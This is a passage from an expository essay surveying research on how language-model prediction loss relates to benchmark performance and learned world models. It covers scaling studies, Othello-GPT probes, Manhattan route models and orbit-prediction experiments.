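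Their best evidence about transfer comes from chess. They trained models on the same games in two formats. In one, the moves came first and the final board position followed, which makes the position easy to work out. In the other, the position came first and the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second format gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. The researchers then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the model given the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, even though it had been worse at predicting its training text.

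This experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. Judging a position starts from a description of the board, and only one of the models was trained to predict what came next from such descriptions. That model may have benefited from practice with the format rather than from a larger amount of structure in general.

The other evidence is broader but weaker, and all of it is correlational. The researchers estimate that web text has more epiplexity than chess games, and that chess games have more than small colour images, in which over 99% of the information looks random. This agrees with the common experience that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images does, but it compares only a few very different kinds of data. They also examined an existing method for selecting training text that had improved performance on other tasks and on text from other sources.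 The text it selected had higher epiplexity than the usual mixture.

Finzi and colleagues warn that a high value on their measure does not guarantee that what a model has learned will help with a particular task, because the measure captures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". The estimate from the loss curve also includes recurring facts and stock phrases that the model memorises, since storing them lowers the loss just as learning a rule does. A high figure for web text could therefore reflect many names and idioms, a few general methods, or a mixture of the two.

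## Whether lower loss goes with better task performance

Mathematics does not settle how much a given improvement in prediction helps with a given task, so researchers have measured it. They record the loss of many trained models on some text and their scores on some test, then check whether models with lower loss score higher. They usually do, but the exceptions show which conditions must hold before a low loss counts as evidence of ability.

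### Test scores of 31 public models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 base models from different developers on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks covered three areas, and for each area they collected roughly 100 million characters of matching text: web pages for knowledge and common sense, mostly Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematics. The text dated from June to October 2023, the latest they could get, so the models were less likely to have trained on it. They measured loss on this text in bits per character.

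The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, where −1 would put every model on a falling straight line. Average scores predicted from the line were typically off by 3.1 percentage points. Rewording a prompt can shift a score by about two points, so there is little room for a better fit. At most 19 models can be included in an average over all three areas, because Huang and colleagues tested the other 12, which specialise in code or mathematics, only in their own area.

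The correlation depended on the choice of text. It was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. When models solved school mathematics problems by writing short programs, their scores correlated more closely with loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with loss on either alone. The result therefore applies to loss on text that resembles the test, as one would expect if an average over all text can hide poor predictions in a rare subject.

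Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than the line predicted. Huang and colleagues found signs that these models had trained on practice questions from two of the benchmarks, and even on test questions from one of them, so they left Qwen out of the mathematics fit. This was reasonable, but it means that the reported correlation describes models with no obvious sign of having trained on benchmark questions. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line on two programming benchmarks. The researchers suspect that private training data is the reason, but they couldn't check. Benchmark scores can evidently rise without a matching improvement in general prediction.

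The study excludes poorly trained models because their scores are too noisy. It also excludes long prompts and post-trained models. These exclusions probably make the relationship look more consistent than it is.

### Predicting one loss from another

Many small models do no better than chance, which makes accuracy a coarse measure for them, so researchers often use the loss on the correct answer instead. They give the model a question followed by its correct answer and record how much probability the model assigns to the words of the answer.

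Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, did this for 11 benchmarks. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora, one of which was entirely computer code. They found that a model's loss on its own training corpus predicts its loss on other text by a simple formula:

loss on other text ≈ K × (loss on training corpus − E)^κ + F

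Here E is the estimated lowest loss any model could reach on the training corpus. F is the loss such a model would still have on the other text, so a high F means that even a model that predicts the training corpus as well as possible would predict the other text poorly. The researchers fit K and κ to the data.

The exponent κ determines whether later improvements help more or less than earlier ones. Suppose K is 1, and training reduces the excess over E from 0.8 bits to 0.4 and then to 0.2. If κ is 2, the loss on the other text falls by 0.48 bits and then by 0.12, which is 1.2 bits per bit of improvement at first and 0.6 later. If κ is 0.5, the other loss falls by 0.26 bits and then by 0.19, which is 0.65 bits per bit of improvement at first and 0.93 later.

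For many pairs of corpora, κ was close to 1. The clearest exceptions were models trained on English web pages and tested on code, where each further improvement in English helped less. On the benchmarks, κ was often below 1, so each further improvement helped more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that some test questions may resemble a rare part of the training corpus, which models learn only when they are larger or trained for longer. They also found that F was often well above the loss that a model could reach by training on the other text directly, even when the two corpora looked alike.

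*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that only a change of training text moved such curves a long way. The study used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and compared models that differed in only one respect. Changing the size of the model, the length of text it could process or the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect, and changing the tokens usually had a small one. Architecture also mattered little. Llama is a transformer, which can use every earlier token directly, while Mamba keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, yet the two followed nearly the same curves.

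The table gives their results for models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training text | Model | Average loss on five general corpora | Average loss on answers to five benchmarks | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
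| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, 3.58, but their losses on benchmark answers are 4.04 and 4.78 respectively. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational content, while C4 is a more general collection of web pages. The models trained on the Pile predict general text best, yet they do worse on the answers than the FineWeb-Edu models. More than 80% of the gap in answer loss between the two Llama models comes from MMLU, whose exam questions resemble the material on educational pages. On two of the other benchmarks, the C4 model is slightly better. Much of the FineWeb-Edu model's advantage may therefore come from how closely its training text resembles the test, rather than from a general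 ability to reason.

When trained on the same text, the two architectures get similar results, but the one with lower loss on general text does not always have lower loss on the answers. On FineWeb-Edu, for example, Llama has lower loss on general text but higher loss on the answers.

In these studies, a smooth fall in the loss on answers is weaker evidence of problem solving than it appears, because the loss can fall without the model getting better at choosing the right answer. In the experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Mamba's loss on the answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, fell along the predicted curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance. For example, suppose a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1% to 1%, while the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.2% to 2%. The loss on the correct answer has fallen by 3.3 bits, but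 the wrong answer is still twice as likely. Such a model has probably learned what answers to science questions sound like.

### Repeated and paraphrased text

If the training text sets the curve, reusing one corpus in different ways should not shift it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) provides a test, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters trained on text from a single corpus, Dolma-3. Some models were trained on each document once, others on the same documents many times, and a third group also on paraphrases. A separate language model wrote up to 16 paraphrases of a document, in forms such as a table or a list of questions and answers.

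Qin and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much a reused token is worth compared with a fresh one. They found that this depends on the size of the model and the amount of fresh text, and that reuse eventually stops helping. They also compared held-out loss with task performance, and on every task the runs from all three groups fell on a single curve. They measured performance by accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a passage, and by loss on the correct answers for harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They conclude that held-out loss predicts capability regardless of how a model was trained.

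The agreement across methods is impressive, since one might expect a model that reads a page sixty times to learn something different from one that reads sixty pages. The paraphrases also change the style of the training text, so the curve held under at least a mild change of data. Still, the researchers present the agreement in graphs and don't report a number for how closely the runs fit the curve, and all the text comes from one corpus or paraphrases of it. The models were also too small to solve many of the mathematics or programming problems, so the researchers measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy. The results therefore don't show whether two models with equal loss would solve the same number of hard problems.

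### Tasks that break the pattern

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a much less regular relationship between loss and task performance. They re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several corpora. On 18 of the tasks (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so that one could predict a large model's score from the scores of small models. On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, went up and down, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

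The 39% figure measures how often the improvement is predictable, not how often lower loss helps. The other 61% of tasks include some on which models suddenly improve and some with a noisy upward trend, and in both cases better prediction still goes with better performance. But performance did decline on some tasks.

A study published in October 2026 found that Pythia 160M's score on one ability fell below chance during training while the loss kept falling. The model has 160 million parameters and belongs to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score at chance, so a score below chance suggests that the model had learned a pattern that helps with ordinary text but leads to the wrong answer on the test.

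Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured loss on program code. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains very little, so a C4 model with a given loss on code has to be better at everything else. Even with the same training text, held-out text and task, details such as the number of answer choices could change the shape of the trend. CommonsenseQA, for example, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another.

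Some of the irregularity may come from the experiments. One task seemed to have no trend only because the models in that study had too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues drew on just two projects and acknowledge that better methods may make these relationships more reliable. The contrast with the 2024 comparison of public models is also less stark than it looks, because Huang and colleagues reduced noise by averaging over tasks, choosing text to match those tasks and leaving out weak models.

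Lourie and Cho, two of the same researchers, have since tried to reconcile the findings with other collaborators. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), they argue that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as their training text is the same, even when nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. This is compatible with the irregular trends, because two models with equal loss can perform equally well on a task even if performance rises, falls or jumps as loss changes.

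The 2026 paper takes this principle largely from Mayilvahanan and colleagues and adds one check. It compares two versions of the transformer that rescale their internal signals at different points, trained on the same text at sizes from 4 million to 134 million parameters. On several easy benchmarks, accuracy depended on the loss and not on the version. This supports the principle for small models and easy questions. The paper also claims that loss "fully captures capability" when the data is held fixed, but the evidence does not establish this, because the main study behind the claim measured loss on answers and not whether the models answered correctly.

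According to the paper, small models have also seemed so unpredictable because they are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not make out a regular relation between size and loss, but with 256 combinations it was clear. This sensitivity explains some irregularities in the loss, but a well-tuned model can still get worse at a task as its loss falls.

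The condition about training text also helps explain the finding by Shlegeris and colleagues that even small models predict tokens better than people do. People learn from different material than language models do, and in a different way, so nothing in the research on matched models suggests that their scores should be comparable. Loss can rank models with similar histories, but it can't place a person, a small network and a table of strings on one general scale of ability.

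### How a small fall in loss can hide a new skill

The loss of large models falls smoothly as they grow, while some of their abilities seem to appear suddenly. To explain this, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with those useful for the largest share of tokens. In this account, the network learns each one abruptly, but there are so many that the average loss falls smoothly.

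The mathematics is short. Rank the skills by how often they are useful, and suppose that skill number k matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where α is some positive number. If each skill saves the same number of bits when it is needed, then a network that has learned the first n skills still has an excess loss proportional to

Σ k^(−(1+α)), summed over all k greater than n

which for large n is roughly proportional to n^(−α). This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that researchers observe when they plot loss against the size of a model. If α is 0.1, halving the remaining excess takes about a thousand times as many skills (2^10). Most of those skills have a tiny effect on the average.

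Suppose one token in 1,000 needs a particular skill, and learning it lowers the loss on each such token by 4 bits, for instance by raising the probability of the correct token from 5% to 80%. The average loss falls by only 0.004 bits per token, too little for anyone to detect the new skill from the average. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by more than ten times as much, 0.05, in their average loss on general text, and the one with the lower loss did worse on the benchmark answers.

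A test can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem has five steps, each depending on one token of this kind, and the model has to get all five right. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is the fifth power of its chance of getting one step right.

| Probability of the right token at each step | Average loss above its final value (bits per token) | Chance of solving the problem |
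|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.001% |
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 0.001 | 1% |
| 80% | 0 | 33% |

The model improves steadily, with its average loss falling by the same tiny amount at each stage, but the number of problems it solves barely changes until the end, when it jumps. Brandfonbrener and colleagues mention earlier work in which accuracy similarly stayed at chance until the loss fell to a certain level. Measuring the loss on the answers removes these jumps, but the jump in solved problems matters more than the steady fall in loss to someone who needs the problems solved.

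Michaud and colleagues showed that their account works in an artificial task made up of many separate sub-problems, where a network learned each sub-problem abruptly while its average loss fell smoothly. For ordinary text it remains a hypothesis, because nobody has a list of the skills that English requires, and real skills surely overlap and build on each other. Still, it would explain why the training text matters so much for real models, since the text determines how often a skill is useful and therefore when a network learns it. It would also explain why their benchmark performance can improve faster late in training, when the network learns the rarer skills.

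The quantization model fits the view that prediction produces abilities, because under it every fall in loss comes from learning something. But, as in Gwern's pronoun example, the size of the fall does not show which skill a language model has learned.

### Equal loss with different results

So far, researchers have mostly compared loss with task performance in models that have only been pretrained. The relation looks weaker after further training.

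Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models that had the same loss but were not equally useful. They used artificial text, for which they could calculate the true probability of every word. They generated it from three sources: a random grammar, a chain of hidden states, and a language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. Their networks had 2 million to 730 million parameters and learned to fill in a blanked-out word instead of predicting the next one. They trained the networks until the loss was almost as low as possible. At that point, all the models make nearly the same predictions.

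They then tested how well each model could be adapted to another task, such as identifying a hidden state behind a sentence. They either trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations or fine-tuned the model, which means training all of its parameters a little further on examples of the task. Models with the same or almost the same loss performed differently in three situations. Models kept getting better at the new task when pretraining continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models trained with an added objective designed to make them adapt poorly had the same loss as ordinary ones but did worse on the new task.

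Liu and colleagues also considered a hypothetical model that represents each text as the list of correct probabilities for the missing word, and so has the lowest possible loss. A classifier trained on these lists did worse than one trained on the representations inside an ordinary network. The ordinary networks had therefore learned something useful that perfect prediction does not require.

Better transfer correlated with flatness, meaning that small changes to a model's parameters hardly affect its loss. The researchers proved that, for models at the minimum loss, the usual training method tends to move towards flatter solutions because it computes each update from a small random batch of text. These findings support the view that language models learn transferable structure, but they complicate the argument from loss, because transfer in these experiments depended partly on the training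 method and the size of the network, neither of which can be inferred from the loss.

In the experiments, models learned to predict masked words in simplified text, and their loss came close to the minimum. Models of real text have not come that close. The experiments show that models with equal loss can transfer differently to other tasks, but not that this happens often in practice.

Reizinger and colleagues, in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024), turned this into a more general argument. They point out that the loss constrains a model only on text that the source produces. Suppose every training string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aabb", so no string starts with b. Given the opening "baa", one model might add a single b to make the numbers equal, while another might continue at random. Both can have the lowest possible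 loss, because predictions after an opening that never occurs don't affect the loss.

Much the same holds for very rare text, which barely affects average loss. Reizinger and colleagues apply this point to the ability to learn from examples in a prompt and, building on Liu and colleagues, to how well a model responds to fine-tuning. They conclude that low loss on unseen text cannot by itself explain such abilities.

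Equal loss on one source of text does not determine how models behave on another. In principle, a model could have perfect loss and behave bizarrely elsewhere, though I think it is fair to object that this is only a mathematical possibility. Real training does not pick at random among all the networks with a given loss, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that quite different architectures trained on the same text gave similar results on other data. But if models with equal loss usually behave alike on unfamiliar text, something besides the loss must be making them do so, presumably the training text together with the kinds of solution that networks and training methods favour.

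A model with better loss also sometimes gives worse results. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After the same kind of training to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining had made the parameters more sensitive, so later changes to them did more damage. This sensitivity is nearly the opposite of the flatness that went with good transfer in the experiments on artificial text.

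A February 2026 study found something similar with weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. Some models with a higher pretraining loss performed better after fine-tuning.

A difference of 2% is small next to the gap between a good model and a poor one, and these results don't suggest that developers would do better with a high loss. A little fine-tuning will not turn a model that predicts text very badly into a good assistant. But the results do limit the principle that loss determines capability when the training text is fixed. That principle seems to work reasonably well for base models tested as they are, though it works less well for what a model can become after post-training.

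### What correlation and intervention can show

The correlation of −0.93 that Huang and colleagues found between loss and test scores could arise simply because both depend on the amount of computation, even if better prediction does not produce better task performance. Larger models trained on more text have both lower losses and higher scores. Suppose computation had a correlation of −0.96 with loss and +0.96 with scores, and nothing else connected the two. Loss and scores would then have a correlation of −0.92, almost the same as the observed value.

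Experiments that change one thing at a time can test this explanation. If size improved performance by some route unrelated to prediction, the larger of two models with equal loss should do better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found almost no such advantage between models trained on the same text. So most of the benefit of a bigger model seems to go along with its better predictions, at least when loss is measured on benchmark answers. This is the best evidence for the inference from any comparison across models, and a correlation among public models could not have provided it.

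Researchers can change the loss only by changing something else, such as the training text, the size of the model, the length of training or the weight decay. The effect on performance depends on what they change. Training a larger model on the same text usually lowers the loss and improves performance. Attaching a table of strings to a model, as in *Infini-gram*, lowered the loss but did not improve the model's writing in preliminary tests. Longer pretraining of OLMo-1B led to worse results after fine-tuning. Switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu greatly improved predictions of exam answers, while the average loss on general text stayed the same.

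How well a model performs at a given loss depends on how it reached that loss, so low loss is better understood as a sign of what the model has learned than as the cause of good performance. It is a more reliable sign when the models being compared have learned from the same text in similar ways. To show that a learned structure explains why a model solves a problem, a researcher would have to identify the structure, alter it, and see whether the solution changes.

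## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are known

Researchers can choose a small world whose rules they know, such as a board game or a street map, and write out sequences that obey those rules. They train a network from scratch on these sequences alone and confirm that it predicts new ones well. Then they test whether it has learned the rules or found some other way to predict.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

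In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that are filled at the start. Nothing in the input indicated that two squares were neighbours, or that there was a board. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games with random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games.

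On unseen games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network had not simply stored games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

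They then looked for the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sequence. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The best probe, a two-layer network, was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. A probe can sometimes work out the answer itself from raw information in the activations, so they also trained probes on the activations of an untrained Othello-GPT. Those were wrong on about 26% of squares, so training had made the board much easier to read from the activations.

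A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations partway through the calculation until the probe gave a different colour for one square, then let the network finish. If the network relied on this representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. In 1,000 such tests, its predictions had an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included plus legal moves left out), compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. In another 1,000 tests, they used altered boards that no legal game could produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network could apply the rules to positions that could never have occurred in its training data.

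The probe needed two layers because a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on at least 20% of squares. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that this result depends on how the board is described. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that a linear probe works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour is then the product of its ownership and whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot compute.

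These experiments became the classic evidence for the third step of the argument, that a model with low loss on unseen text has learned regularities of the process behind it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites the 2023 study as evidence that the linear representation affects the network's predictions, but it also cites a 2024 investigation that found Othello-GPT's model of the game to be fragmented. According to that investigation, the network computes the board with many rules of thumb instead of one general procedure. The board representation can still be real and useful, but a collection of rules of thumb is more likely to have gaps.

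### A street map of Manhattan

Checking that a model's top prediction is legal can be a very weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one seventh will suggest only legal moves in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random, no model can have a lower loss than this one until the first column fills, near the end of the game.

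A model that is right about which tokens can come next after every possible sequence has provably recovered the rules, but being right after nearly every sequence guarantees much less. Two Connect Four boards can differ in how full their columns are and still allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a model can confuse them for a long time without making a mistake.

Vafa and colleagues therefore devised tests that look further ahead. One takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The other takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model picks out the continuations that are legal after only one of them. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, here 1%. (*Verification of the Implicit World Model* objects that such thresholds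 are sensitive and proposes a method without them, though Vafa and colleagues did try other values.)

Their main example used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between these points and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set contained only shortest paths, a second allowed for variation from causes such as traffic, and a third contained random walks. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on pairs of start and end points that had not occurred together in training.

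| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same continuations allowed from the same state (1 is perfect) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with variations | about 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

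The first model found the true shortest path 97% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its activations in 91% of cases. It seemed to have learned the map by the standards of the Othello study, but when two routes had reached the same place with the same destination, it rarely allowed the same continuations after both.

In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. A typical route in its training data has about 40 tokens, so roughly two thirds of routes would have had no detour. A single detour therefore seems to have usually made the model fail.

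They also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when real streets could not explain a route. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors would not have had this effect, because the map was much closer to the real one when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate.

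The training data explains part of the failure. A model trained only on shortest paths never had to predict what a driver does after a wrong turn, and it should give little probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. Its training loss barely constrained its predictions on such routes, just as loss on strings of a's followed by b's does not constrain what a model does with a string starting with b. This explanation fits the random-walk model less well, because any legal turn could occur in its training data. That model told different states apart almost perfectly and handled most detours, but it recognised two routes to the same state as equivalent only half the time.

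The two versions of Othello-GPT performed differently on the same tests. The version trained on random games passed them, and it finished games almost perfectly after forced detours. The version trained on championship games failed both tests, although the two versions had looked similar on a legal-move test and a probe. Championship players avoid most of the legal moves, so their games reveal less about the rules. But there were also far fewer championship games, and the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the amount of data.

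### Training a model to predict its own next state

A transformer can use every earlier token directly, so it can compute each prediction from the full list of turns, perhaps by different methods for different lists. It does not have to summarise the route as a current intersection and a destination.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second training task to remove this freedom. While the transformer learns to predict tokens, a small extra network uses the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token to predict the final activations at the following position. Training adjusts both networks to make this prediction accurate. The researchers prove that if both tasks succeed perfectly, the activations at each position contain everything about the past needed to predict the whole future. The extra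 network is not needed after training.

They repeated the taxi experiment with random walks and a 75% chance of a detour at each turn. They also trained the models for six passes through the data instead of one, because the models were still improving after the first.

| Training | Same continuations from the same state | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, one pass (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.50 | 74% |
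| Next token, six passes | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens, six passes | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next activations, six passes | 0.71 | 95% |

Longer training on ordinary next-token prediction seems to account for about half of the improvement with detours and most of the improvement in recognising equivalent routes, though other details of the two studies may differ. Predicting several future tokens helped with detours as much as the new method did. The map drawn from the new model's routes still had a few false streets, most of them short. So the original result was partly due to incomplete training, and the new objective reduces the remaining errors without eliminating them. All these models had chosen a legal next turn about 100% of the time, so that test would not have shown that more training was worthwhile.

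The method also helped with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Models trained in the ordinary way solved 33% of puzzles with new targets, compared with up to 59% for the new method and up to 57% for models trained to predict several tokens. The effect was much smaller with real text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and the average score on standard benchmarks rose only from 58.8% to 59.2% in the better of two versions. That version's perplexity on held-out text was slightly worse, 10.88 against 10.52.

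### What a model infers from a few examples

People applying what they have learned to a new kind of problem often have only a few examples of it. Vafa and colleagues designed their 2025 test, the inductive bias probe, around this situation. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some explanations over others when the data allow several. A model that has learned to represent Othello games as boards should prefer explanations based on boards when it learns something new about the game.

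Their simplest example is a walk along a line with five positions. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay", and the only rule is that the walker cannot step off either end. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each of the five positions a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves and attach to each the label of the position where it ends.
3. Train a copy of the model a little further on these examples, so that it learns to give the labels.
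4. Record the labels that this copy gives to other sequences.
5. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting each time from the original model.
6. Check how often the copies give the same label to two sequences that end in the same place, and how often they give different labels to two that end in different places.

Step 4 of the probe has no single right answer, because 100 examples may not determine every label. The probe tests only whether the model generalises by position. The two scores range from 0, for a model whose answers carry no information about position, to 1.

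All the trained models always chose legal moves. A transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for treating different positions differently. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high for lines with two positions and fell as the researchers added positions.

In Othello, the trained transformer chose a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe's two measures. A transformer that had not been trained on any games, given the same small sets of labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict 20 million games had not made the network more likely to rely on the state of the board when fitting the labels.

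Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards by their legal next moves instead. Two quite different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so telling them apart is less useful for predicting the next move. The transformer's score for distinguishing between different boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't, and the four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. They also trained a model to draw the board after each sequence. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board matched those on the real one.

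This result need not contradict that of Li and colleagues, whose probe could read nearly every square, because a network can contain detailed information about the board without using it as the basis for learning something new. Random labels are also a demanding test, since a model benefits only from recognising that two sequences lead to exactly the same board, and not from partial information such as the number of black discs.

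Training on game prediction helped the models considerably on more natural tasks. When asked which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer that had learned to predict games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. On whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. So these networks learned useful, transferable structure about the board, despite their low probe scores. Models with better probe scores tended to transfer better, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and were based on only five kinds of network.

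### Planets without Newton's law

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper concerns planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the same orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits learns only something like Kepler's description or also something like Newton's.

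In one experiment, researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were excellent. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays put.

The inductive bias probe works much as before, except that the state now consists of masses, relative positions and velocities, and the labels are simple functions of these quantities. The trained copies often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in nearly identical ones. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. Even with 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly.

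They also trained the model on forces from 9,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. When they applied the program to the model's predictions for five groups of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and not on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

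The strange formulas show that the predicted forces did not follow any consistent law, but the formulas don't describe what the network computes, because a search for a formula will return one even when it is fitting little more than errors.

It is also reasonable to object to asking for forces, because nobody could work out a planet's mass, or therefore the force on it, from its orbit around a much heavier sun alone. The mass hardly affects the orbit, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the model two examples of the force from each system it was tested on, so it only had to account for distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula was still wrong, because the force in it fell off exponentially with distance instead of with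 the square of the distance.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how the experiment presented the data and how much of the past the model could use. They changed three things.

The first was that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, with nothing to indicate that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the released model had learned only a rough ordering of the bins. The best linear reading of the coordinates explained 86% of their variation, which is probably too coarse for calculating distances. In small experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of bins made the unexplained variation about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cut it by a factor of about 2.2. Possible remedies are to use fewer bins or, better, to give the model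 the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Ordinary numbers also let small errors build up when a model continues from its own predictions, so the planet may end up in the sun or fly away. The second change was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, models using ordinary numbers predicted better than models using bins at every amount of data tested.

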